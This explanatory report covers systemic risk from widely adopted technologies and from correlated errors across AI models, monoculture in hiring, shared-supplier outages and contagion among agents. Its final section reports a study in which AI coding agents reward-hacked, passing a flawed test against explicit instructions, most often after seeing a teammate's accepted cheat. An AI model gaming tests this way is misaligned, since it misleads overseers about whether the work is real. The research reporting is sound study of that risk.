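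In 1945, when penicillin had only just reached ordinary patients, its discoverer, Alexander Fleming, warned in his Nobel lecture that careless dosing would breed resistant microbes. Within a few years, hospitals were struggling with resistant staphylococci. But for several decades doctors could usually switch to a new class of antibiotic, which hid how quickly the older drugs were losing effectiveness.

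*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, a 2024 study in the *Lancet*, estimates that resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 that would not have occurred if the same infections had responded to drugs. It also estimates that resistant infections played some part in 4.71 million deaths that year. The study forecasts that these figures will rise to 1.91 million and 8.22 million in 2050.

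Global deaths from antibiotic resistance increased only minimally between 1990 and 2019. They fell by more than half among children under five, largely because of fewer infections, and rose by more than 80% among people aged 70 and over. But deaths attributable to resistance to carbapenems, which doctors keep for severe infections, rose from 127,000 in 1990 to 216,000 in 2021. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* summarizes surveillance by the World Health Organization, which found resistance in one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 and an increase since 2018 in over 40% of the drug-bacterium combinations it tracks. Nearly half of all countries did not report that year, so the global share is uncertain. The rates are much higher for two common bacteria. *Current State of the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* reports that about 45% of *E. coli* cases and 55% of *K.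 pneumoniae* cases are resistant to third-generation cephalosporins, a standard group of antibiotics.

Simply using fewer antibiotics would be a bad remedy. Some people take them for colds, but many patients elsewhere die because they can't get a drug that works. The *Lancet* study estimates that better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics could together prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. New drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, the group that includes *E. coli*, would prevent about 11 million.

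### A crop with one weakness

The American corn blight of 1970 was severe because most of the crop shared one inherited trait, not because of accumulation or wear. To produce hybrid seed, a company has to stop one parent line from pollinating itself, and for decades companies paid crews to pull off the tassels by hand. In the 1950s they began to use a line from Texas whose plants produced no fertile pollen. Plants inherit this trait only from their mother, through the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. Breeders could vary everything else, so farmers could still choose among many hybrids from many companies, but by 1970 around 80% of American corn had the Texas cytoplasm.

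Researchers in the Philippines reported in 1961 that corn with Texas cytoplasm was unusually vulnerable to a leaf fungus. The fungus strains then common in the United States did little harm to it, and the seed industry kept using it. Then a new strain appeared that produced a toxin that harmed corn with Texas cytoplasm. Geneticists later traced the weakness to the same gene that made the pollen sterile, so the industry had spread the weakness along with the trait it wanted. The blight reached Florida's fields early in 1970 and the Midwest by summer. Average yields fell from 85.9 bushels an acre in 1969 to 72.4 in 1970, according to the Department of Agriculture, and the loss came to about a billion dollars.

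If the blight caused the whole 16% fall, it destroyed about 20% of the vulnerable crop, which made up 80% of the total. Had only a tenth of the crop carried the trait, the same rate of loss would have reduced the national harvest by 2%, less than the ordinary variation caused by weather. The loss would probably have been smaller still, because most spores would have landed on plants they couldn't badly damage and the disease would have spread more slowly. Losses from a shared weakness therefore tend to grow more than proportionally with the share of the crop that has it. A country could also use the seed for many years without any loss, as the United States did, and conclude that it was safe.

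The corn crop recovered quickly. Breeders still had seed with normal cytoplasm, multiplied it over the winter and went back to removing tassels by hand. Yields reached 88.1 bushels in 1971, helped by good weather, and the Texas cytoplasm had mostly gone by 1972. The blight was a systemic failure but far from a catastrophe, because Americans had stored grain and plenty of other food. In Ireland in the 1840s, blight struck a potato crop that was also very uniform, and around a million people died. Government policy made that famine worse, but it was also worse because the poor had almost nothing to fall back on.

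### Cars and nuclear weapons

Cars are a useful test because they killed people from the start and spread as widely as anything on this list. According to federal statistics, annual American road deaths rose from about 13,000 in 1921 to a peak of about 54,600 in 1972. Americans drove roughly 23 times as far in 1972 as in 1921, but deaths per 100 million miles fell from about 24 to 4.3. At the 1921 rate, some 300,000 people would have died in 1972. The rate has since dropped to between 1.2 and 1.3, and annual deaths to around 40,000.

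In 1949 the British statistician R. J. Smeed found a similar pattern across twenty countries. With N vehicles and a population of P, annual road deaths D were approximately

D = 0.0003 × (N × P²)^(1/3)

Smeed's formula, which was fitted to data from the 1930s, predicts that eight times as many vehicles in a fixed population will lead to only twice as many road deaths. Many countries have since had fewer deaths than it predicts.

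Much of this improvement depended on wide use. Once most families owned a car, taxpayers were willing to fund divided highways, insurers had a reason to study crashes, and enough voters were angry for Congress to pass a vehicle safety law in 1966. None of this would have been worth doing for a few thousand enthusiasts. Engineers could also learn from each crash because it had a time, a place and an obvious victim. Exhaust from the same cars was putting lead into children's blood and carbon dioxide into the air, but drivers learned nothing about either from driving. So wide use can make a technology safer, but it seems to do so mainly for harms that people can see and trace to a cause.

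Nuclear weapons are nearly the opposite case. Two bombs killed more than 100,000 people in August 1945, when only one country had any. The first hydrogen bomb, in 1952, was about 700 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, so advances in capability greatly increased the danger while very few countries had the weapons. The number of weapons also matters, since a war fought with thousands of warheads would be far worse than one fought with two. But nine governments hold all of those warheads, and the danger does not depend on millions of people using them in daily life. The frontier claim, that the pace of the capability frontier governs catastrophic risk, therefore fits nuclear weapons well but CFCs very badly.

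### Warnings, substitutes and the choice of cases

Somebody anticipated the harm in all five cases, usually long before governments acted on it.

| Case | Wide use began | Early warning or prediction | Response | Growth of harm with use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1930s to 1960s | 1974 | Treaty in 1987 | Threshold over Antarctica |
| Leaded gasoline | 1920s | 1925 | US phase-down from the 1970s, worldwide end in 2021 | Roughly proportional |
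| Fossil fuels | 19th century | 1896 | Treaties since 1992, emissions still near their record | Proportional for temperature, probably faster for damage |
| Antibiotics | 1940s | 1945 | Global action plan in 2015, resistance still a growing threat | Threshold, then leveling off |
| Texas-cytoplasm corn | 1950s to 1960s | 1961 | Seed replaced by 1972 | Faster than proportional |

The warnings varied widely in quality. Molina and Rowland named the chemical, the mechanism and the place where the damage would occur. Arrhenius did not mean to warn anyone. Henderson predicted in 1925, in a speech that Mielke quotes, that leaded fuel would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens to the situation". He was right, but he could not prove it with evidence from two years of limited sales. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest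 to change before anyone can show what is wrong with it.

The availability of substitutes explains much of the difference in how fast each harm ended. Seed companies could return to older corn and aerosol makers could switch to other propellants, but nobody in 1992 had a cheap replacement for coal, oil and gas. Lead was an exception. Henderson told the 1925 conference that chemists at Yale knew of other antiknock agents, and that engineers there thought better engines might do without them. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* describes how General Motors insisted that tetraethyl lead was the only additive that could be used. The alternatives did very little to displace lead for fifty years, until it began to damage the catalytic converters that carmakers needed.

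It also seems to matter whether the people who can switch are the ones who suffer if they don't. Farmers lost their own corn and would not have bought the same seed again, but the Ethyl Corporation lost nothing when leaded gasoline lowered children's IQs. CFCs had a few large producers, some of which stood to sell the replacements, so agreement was easier than it would have been among millions of independent polluters.

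A substitute can also cause a new problem once it is widely used. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced many CFCs, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments amended the Montreal Protocol in 2016 to phase them down, and WMO expects the phase-down to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century.

These five technologies were chosen because they turned out badly. They can show that a mechanism is real and how it worked, but not how often wide use leads to grave harm. Estimating that would require a list of all widely adopted technologies, compiled without knowing how each turned out. The list would include bicycles, eyeglasses and sewing machines, as well as mobile phones, which many people feared would cause an epidemic of brain cancer. Billions of people now have a mobile phone, and brain cancer rates have stayed roughly flat. Looking back only at warnings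 that proved right makes warnings in general seem more reliable than they are.

Some technologies make everyone safer once enough people use them. A measles vaccine protects the person who gets it, and once about 95% of people are immune, the virus can no longer spread widely, so even the unvaccinated are fairly safe.

The choice of cases also biases the lesson in the other direction, because a society that failed completely to handle such a harm might not have left good records. The ozone case would also look very different if Molina and Rowland had worked on something else. Of the five cases, the corn blight was never close to a catastrophe, and lead and resistant infections have killed enormous numbers of people without bringing down a society. Unchecked CFC use very probably would have been catastrophic, and fossil fuels still could be. These two cases are enough to refute a general rule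 that harm from ordinary use stays below the catastrophic level, but they are little help in estimating how likely any particular technology is to exceed that level.

Hybrid corn is the nearest parallel to AI. Firms that buy different products may be relying on the same underlying model, much as farmers bought different hybrids with the same cytoplasm, and years without trouble would be weak evidence of safety. The loss of people's ability to take over when AI fails resembles the loss of effective antibiotics. Each use may be sensible, but together they reduce something everyone needs. Workers can relearn a skill, though, while there is no guarantee of a new antibiotic. CFCs and carbon dioxide are a looser match because they can stay in the air for a century, but dependence on AI can also build up and outlast a decision to use less of it.

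## Correlated errors when many users rely on few models

Suppose people make a million decisions, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. The expected number of errors is 10,000, whether people decide separately or all follow the same advice. If the errors are independent, their standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100, so the total will almost always fall between 9,700 and 10,300. If the errors are fully shared, there is a 99% chance that none of the decisions are wrong and a 1% chance that all of them are.

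The average is the same in both cases, but shared errors are more dangerous if a society can correct only a limited number of errors at once. If the limit is 20,000, independent errors will practically never exceed it, while fully shared errors will exceed it by 980,000 one time in a hundred.

Users of AI are somewhere between these extremes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that, by late 2025, three companies supplied 88% of the market for language models that businesses build into their own software. But market share doesn't measure how often these companies' models make mistakes in the same cases.

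### The effective number of independent decisions

Let N be the number of decisions, σ² the variance of the error in each one, and ρ the correlation between the errors in any two of them. The variance of the total is the sum of N individual variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average) = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term comes from mistakes specific to each decision. These tend to cancel out, so the term shrinks as N grows. The second term comes from whatever the decisions have in common, and it stays the same regardless of N.

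The average of n fully independent decisions would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for n gives the effective number of independent decisions:

n = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With N = 100 and ρ = 0.5, this is 100/50.5, or about 2. A hundred judges whose errors correlate that strongly provide about as much information as two independent ones, and adding thousands more would not help, because n can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Statisticians developed this measure for surveys, but it works equally well for AI. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applies it to five language models with a correlation of about 0.52, which together provide as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

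Even a weak correlation matters when N is very large. In the example of a million decisions:

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the number of errors | Effective number of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| 0.5 | about 70,000 | about 2 |
| 1 | about 99,500 | 1 |

Researchers usually measure how often several models get the same question wrong, but in daily life people mostly ask different questions. If a million patients with unrelated complaints consult one model that errs 1% of the time, it will probably misjudge about 10,000 of them, much as a million separate doctors with the same error rate would. The total becomes unpredictable only if many of the cases share a feature that makes the model fail, such as a new disease. So a correlation of 0.5 between two models can't simply go into the table as the correlation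 between a million decisions.

### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Shared errors can do damage without any unusual event. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyzes two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking.

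The result depends on two conditions:

1. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking is better on average than the second candidate in that ranking. The firm that hires second then does better with a fresh opinion than with the next name on its rival's list.
2. The firm that hires second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind.

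If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will buy regardless of what its rival does. Yet both firms would do better on average if neither bought it.

For example, suppose that only the best of three candidates can do the job. The human evaluators rank that person first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm does so 60.5% of the time. In the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order, each firm has these chances of hiring the right person:

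| Choice of the two firms | Chance for a firm using the algorithm | Chance for a firm using its own evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | – | 44.2% |
| One uses each method | 46.5% | 43.0% |
| Both use the algorithm | 43.9% | – |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, both end up with 43.9% instead of 44.2%, because when the algorithm misses the right person for one firm, it is likely to miss the right person for the other too.

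The loss in this example is tiny, and it would disappear if the algorithm were much better than the humans. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. In one, the firms lose about 4%, and in another, with three firms, average utility falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. Their conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but not in every model of ranking. In the Plackett–Luce model, which fills each place in the ranking by a weighted lottery among the remaining candidates, a second independent opinion has no advantage over the shared one.

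The loss is also limited under some conditions. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that firms choosing freely among sources of advice get at least half of the best achievable total value if no hire has negative value and, roughly, each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If sources can violate the second condition without limit, the loss can also grow without limit. The guarantee is therefore weakest against systematic bias, which is one of the main fears about a shared algorithm.

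### How alike the models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison. It covers 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts downloadable models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. The researchers also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so on the leaderboards the researchers counted how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong.

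When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture were more likely to make the same errors. So were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from Writer, a company with no publicly stated link to that model, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

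Studies from 2026 mostly agree that models' errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average error correlation of 0.39, making them equivalent to 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of about a thousand items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model (90.5%), even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

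Adding a model from a second company may not reduce correlated errors much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six frontier models judged which of two answers was better. The average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different providers and 0.40 between Google's own models. It was only 0.07 between a frontier model and a downloadable one. By the formula, one frontier judge and one downloadable judge are together worth 1.87 independent judges, about the same as all six frontier judges (1.88). But the downloadable model is weaker and makes more mistakes, so the mixed panel won't always vote more accurately.

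Not every study finds that the best models make similar errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared errors on 62 tasks and found a correlation of just 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two most accurate models, while eight others correlated at about 0.90. Similarity seems to depend heavily on the task, so a single figure may not apply everywhere.

### Forecasts by models and by people

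In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions that the forecasting site Metaculus had already settled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers they had probably seen in training. Three forecasters with errors this correlated are worth about 1.2 independent ones. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes.

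The 0.77 figure probably exaggerates how similar the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If two people independently give each of the same fair coin tosses a 50% chance of heads, their errors will be perfectly correlated, even though neither is biased. Some of the correlation must come from events that nobody could have foreseen.

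Spiro also tested whether the models' biases had spread to people. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus community's forecasts from just before that month with those from February 2023 or soon after. The forecasts had shifted somewhat toward what the models would later predict, with a correlation of 0.20. But they had also moved toward the truth, and once Spiro allowed for this, he found no significant influence from the models.

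This is weak evidence that people are safe from the models' biases. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. It covered the first months after ChatGPT's release, when few forecasters could have relied on it. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their forecasts were much more accurate than any of the three models'.

In a third comparison, the community already tended to err on the same topics as the models before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87 across five categories of question. Afterward the correlation was −0.28, but with only five categories this change could easily be due to chance. Spiro infers that the models learned their biases from people. If so, AI may add little new bias but make an existing one harder to correct, because someone who looks for a second opinion gets the same opinion again.

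### What counts as too much agreement

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that whether models' errors seem suspiciously correlated depends heavily on how much correlation one expects. Suppose two models each get every easy question right and 60% of the hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Each model is right 80% of the time. An analyst who knows only their overall accuracy would expect both to be wrong on 4% of questions (20% of 20%). They are both wrong on 8%, because all their errors fall on the hard half. The analyst would find a correlation of 0.25 between their errors, even though on any particular question, an error by one model doesn't make an error by the other more likely.

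Jo and his colleagues reanalyzed the two leaderboards Kim's team had studied, using a baseline that allows for the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess agreement on HELM disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

But their second experiment suggests that this correction can hide real similarity. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, the method found almost no correlation because it attributed whatever those models all got wrong to difficulty. The similarity reappeared when they added models from other companies. On the Hugging Face data, which cover more varied models, some monoculture remained, and it followed the models' origins rather than their skills. They recommend that researchers justify their choice of baseline and models, and check whether their conclusions hold under other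 reasonable choices.

Their criticism matters more for explaining why models agree than for judging the danger. If every model fails on the same hard cases, society has to deal with all those failures together, whatever the cause. But the cause affects the remedy, since switching to another model won't help if the question is hard for all of them. The most useful baseline for measuring how much risk AI adds is the errors of the people it replaces, which are also correlated. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

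### Does a shared algorithm shut people out?

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) popularized the worry that employers who share a screening system will all reject the same people. Raghavan, who helped start the debate about monoculture, now thinks critics have overstated the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan point out that employers have a roughly fixed number of jobs to fill. If every firm uses the same ranking, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on. The same number of people end up without a job as when every firm has its own ranking. Separate rankings can even exclude someone whom every firm likes. For example, if 90 firms all rank a candidate second and each hires a different favorite, that candidate gets no job.

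Hiring data show that shared screening concentrates rejections on the same people. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. Its algorithms advised against 42% of applications on average. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for every one. If each application had independently had a 42% chance of rejection, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Some of the gap may be due to weaker applicants, but every applicant would have passed at least one of the company's models. Applicants would need to send 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

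Hedden and Raghavan would reply that passing a screen is of little use to someone who doesn't get the job. They seem to be right about the number of people excluded, and a simulation by Kim and colleagues is consistent with this. When firms interviewed only the top quarter of applicants and each firm picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview from any of 20 firms. Choosing applicants at random would have left out almost nobody. But when each firm had one job to fill and each applicant could accept only one offer, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all firms used the same model.

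The same people may also be excluded year after year. Hedden and Raghavan expect a decent algorithm to take account of new credentials and recent performance, but Pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days. Another complaint, about fairness, doesn't depend on the total number of jobs. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* argues that people with a claim to something have a serious grievance if they never had any chance of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan answer that candidates differ in merit, so fairness may not require giving everyone a chance. That answer is reasonable if the algorithm measures merit well, but it doesn't address the grievance of someone the algorithm has misjudged.

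They acknowledge that their discussion of agency, meaning people's ability to improve their own prospects, is inconclusive. A single algorithm makes persistence less useful. In Kim's simulation, applicants who sent 30 applications instead of one were about seven times as likely to get a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used the same model. This smaller advantage may be fairer to people who can't apply everywhere. A single algorithm also gives people more reason to try to game it, though an average of many algorithms would be harder to fool.

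Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about exploration the most compelling. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone who shares that record may abandon it for good. If groups keep separate records, the option gets several chances. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a single shared record leads to this mistake more often than separate records do. They add that platforms such as Netflix deliberately try out less promising options, and that one algorithm could pool the information of many. In their simulations of hiring, such a pooled system made better choices than either separate algorithms or an ordinary shared one. However, they doubt that anyone could build it in practice.

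Their defense depends largely on the number of jobs being fixed, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. The number of correct diagnoses isn't fixed, so one patient's misdiagnosis doesn't help another patient get a correct one.

### Training models that fail separately

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether several models trained on the same data can avoid failing the same person. If five banks each trained a model on independent data, and each model had a 10% chance of misjudging a certain applicant, the chance of all five misjudging her would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

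If the banks share training data, it may contain nobody like her, and all five models may then reject her however they are trained. If one person in a thousand belongs to her group, a dataset of a thousand people has a 37% chance of including none of them. Getting that chance below 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data, and getting it below one in a million takes about 14 times as much. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the data required must grow at this logarithmic rate.

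The prospects are better when errors come from the random choices that training involves, such as the order in which a model sees its examples. A training method is replicable if, with those choices held fixed, it nearly always reaches the same verdict on a person when it trains on a different sample. Let q be the chance that one model misjudges her and r the chance that the verdict changes with the sample. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √r of possible datasets, the chance that k models all misjudge her is at most

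(2q + √r)^k

With q = 10%, r = 1% and k = 5, the bound is about 0.24%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. Oddly, this implies that a method whose results barely depend on the data can produce usefully different models from one dataset. But it needs a lot of data to do so, and giving each model its own share usually takes less. The theorems cover yes-or-no classifiers that firms train themselves. They don't show how to get independent errors from language models already trained on much of the same internet data.

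### When correlated errors become catastrophic

In hiring, shared errors are mainly unfair to the people an algorithm misjudges. Even if every employer used the same one, the jobs would still get filled, perhaps by slightly worse candidates. In medicine, shared errors could kill many people. If three doctors each have a 10% chance of missing a patient's disease and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If they all rely on the same model, that chance could be as high as 10%. But this harm would still grow roughly in proportion to the number of patients, and hospitals would have time to notice a pattern.

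A shared blind spot becomes catastrophic only if something triggers it in a great many places at once, the damage outruns people's ability to notice the problem and take over, and the harm is very hard to reverse. Farmers lost much of the 1970 corn crop to a shared weakness but replaced the seed within two years. An epidemic that most hospitals' models mistook for something harmless would be more dangerous, because the infection would keep spreading during the delay. A security flaw that AI had written into software around the world would also be more dangerous. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) finds that AI standardizes programmers' conventions more than their methods of solving problems, and warns that uniformity may be harmless in ordinary conditions but increase exposure to a shared blind spot. A provider outage or AI traders all selling at once could also trigger a catastrophe,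 though through different mechanisms.

This risk can grow with adoption alone. Suppose that AI makes a share a of a very large number of decisions, that its errors correlate at ρ, and that human errors are independent and equally frequent. The variance formula then gives a variance of the average close to a²ρσ². In the example of a million decisions, with a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation is about 1,000 errors when AI makes 10% of the decisions and about 10,000 when it makes all of them. The limit of 20,000 errors is therefore ten standard deviations above the expected number in the first case and one in the second, even though the model is equally good in both. Human errors also correlate, so the real increase would be smaller.

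Progress at the frontier could reduce the risk from correlated errors. If a model's error rate fell from 10% to 1% while the correlation doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, the shared part of the variance, ρσ², would still fall by more than three quarters. But people have less reason to check a model that is right 99% of the time, so fewer of them will be practiced at checking it when it fails.

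## Outages and bad behavior that spread through shared systems

AI systems can fail together even if their models have nothing in common. If two hospitals use models from different companies, and both companies rent computers in the same data center, a power cut there stops both models at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which one supplier's fault stops everyone who depends on that supplier. In contagion, by contrast, one system's fault causes the next. If one hospital's model enters a wrong diagnosis in a patient's record and another hospital's model relies on that record, the mistake spreads even though the second model is working normally.

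### Outages at shared suppliers

Backups are less useful than they look when they can fail for the same reason as the system they back up. Suppose a firm can switch between two AI providers, each unavailable 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, the firm will lose both 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a supplier they share, the firm will lose both for more than nine hours a year.

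On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a defective software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Airlines grounded flights, bank systems went offline and hospitals canceled appointments, Data Center Dynamics reported. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, which *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) puts at less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was far greater than that share would suggest because CrowdStrike's customers include enterprises that run many critical services, according to David Weston, a Microsoft vice president quoted in *Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices* (Gately, 2024).

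CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix machines that had already crashed. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, and it took until July 25 to get about 97% back online.

An outage of Microsoft 365, which provides email and office software, lasted about 24 hours on November 12 and 13, 2026. It hit governments from Australia to the United States, delayed trading firms and disrupted airline communications (Claims Journal, *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show*, 2026). Hospitals, courts and sheriff's offices lost email (Sellers, *Hospitals, airlines and governments hit by Microsoft outage*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were among the affected customers. Estimates of the insured losses range from $100 million to $700 million (Howard, *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, 2026). Microsoft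 said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had caused the outage.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the global Outlook outage to a hidden defect in the servers that connect users to their mailboxes. Three ordinary events coincided to expose the defect: planned maintenance, a shift of traffic from the Teams chat service, and the busiest hours in North America. As servers stopped responding, the system automatically sent their traffic elsewhere. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in a key gateway had stopped, according to Spiker's *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (2026).

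Redistributing traffic can be dangerous. For example, if a hundred servers share the work equally and each runs at 80% of its capacity, any twenty can fail without users noticing. When the twenty-first fails, the other 79 have more work than they can handle, and they may all go down. The Microsoft outage seems to have involved both mechanisms, since the servers shared a defect and each failure put more strain on the rest.

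Most other large outages ended sooner. In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's data centers in Virginia disrupted Snapchat, Signal, the AI search engine Perplexity and many other services for about fifteen hours. The table draws on *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage* (CRN) and *Microsoft's Californian outage* (Cooter, 2026).

| Outage | Cause | Who lost service | Time to recover |
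|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure, October 2025 | Faulty configuration | Cloud customers in many regions | 8 hours |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | A cleanup job that wrongly withdrew about 1,100 network routes | Customers who use their own internet addresses | 6 hours |
| Microsoft Azure, July 2026 | Accidental removal of network routes | Cloud customers in the western United States | 5 hours |
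| Google Cloud, October 2026 | Power failure in London | Banks, courts, hospitals and thousands of businesses | About 6 hours |

On the morning of September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing center in Memphis and apologized to its "compute partners". Anthropic, which makes Claude, may have been one of them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that Anthropic agreed in May to use all the capacity of a Memphis data center whose chips SpaceXAI owns. A company that had bought Grok as a backup for Claude might have depended on the same data center for both.

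When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok went down on the same morning, Anthropic blamed only "an infrastructure issue", and OpenAI blamed a routing error. ITPro mentions a theory that users who had lost Claude and Grok flocked to ChatGPT and strained it. In that case, the failure would have spread between competitors that share no supplier, but no company has confirmed any link between the outages. OpenAI fixed its routing error in about half an hour, though it had more trouble later, and Grok was down for more than three and a half hours. Google never officially reported a Gemini outage that morning (Schoon, 2026, *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down*), so at least one major alternative probably stayed available.

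### The threshold for spreading

For contagion, the important number is how many new faults each fault causes. Suppose each faulty agent interacts with k others and passes the fault to each with probability p. It then causes an average of

m = k × p

new faults. If m is below 1, each round of spreading is smaller than the last on average, and the fault dies out. If m is above 1, the fault can keep spreading until it runs out of agents to reach.

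With p = 0.05, an agent that has 10 contacts causes 0.5 new faults on average. One original fault then leads to a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., or about two faulty agents. With 30 contacts, m is 1.5, and the tenth round would produce an average of 58 new faults in a large enough network. The fault would still have about a 40% chance of dying out early by chance. If it survived, it would eventually reach about 60% of a large, randomly connected network.

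The agents are equally reliable in both cases, since p is the same. The only difference is that each agent deals with three times as many others, which wider use could cause without any progress at the frontier. As with the Texas corn, years without trouble at 10 contacts per agent would be weak evidence that 30 are safe.

The average number of contacts can also be misleading. Suppose 99 of every 100 agents have 10 contacts and the other has 1,000. The average is 19.9, which puts m just below 1. Yet about half of all links lead to a highly connected agent, which would pass a fault to about 50 others. A shared database or a popular coordinating agent could be this highly connected.

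Anything that lowers p raises the number of contacts a network can tolerate. If agents caught half of the faults before passing them on, 30 contacts would give an m of only 0.75. If a share s of the agents is immune to a fault, m falls to kp(1 − s), so a third of the agents would have to be immune to bring m down from 1.5 to 1. Measles vaccination protects the unvaccinated in the same way. Agents that run on the same model are likely to be susceptible to the same fault, so a model monoculture loses this protection.

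### Cheating among AI agents

The best experimental evidence on this kind of spread is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade code that simply produced the expected wrong answer, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

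When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in groups and could open a shared file of their teammates' code, which marked each piece "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Both sets of agents ran on the same model and had the same rule against cheating.

Vaid then varied the file's description of an identical cheat. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw these cheats went on to cheat. One likely reason is that a rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to pass the test. Catching a fault therefore isn't enough to contain it if other agents can still read the faulty work.

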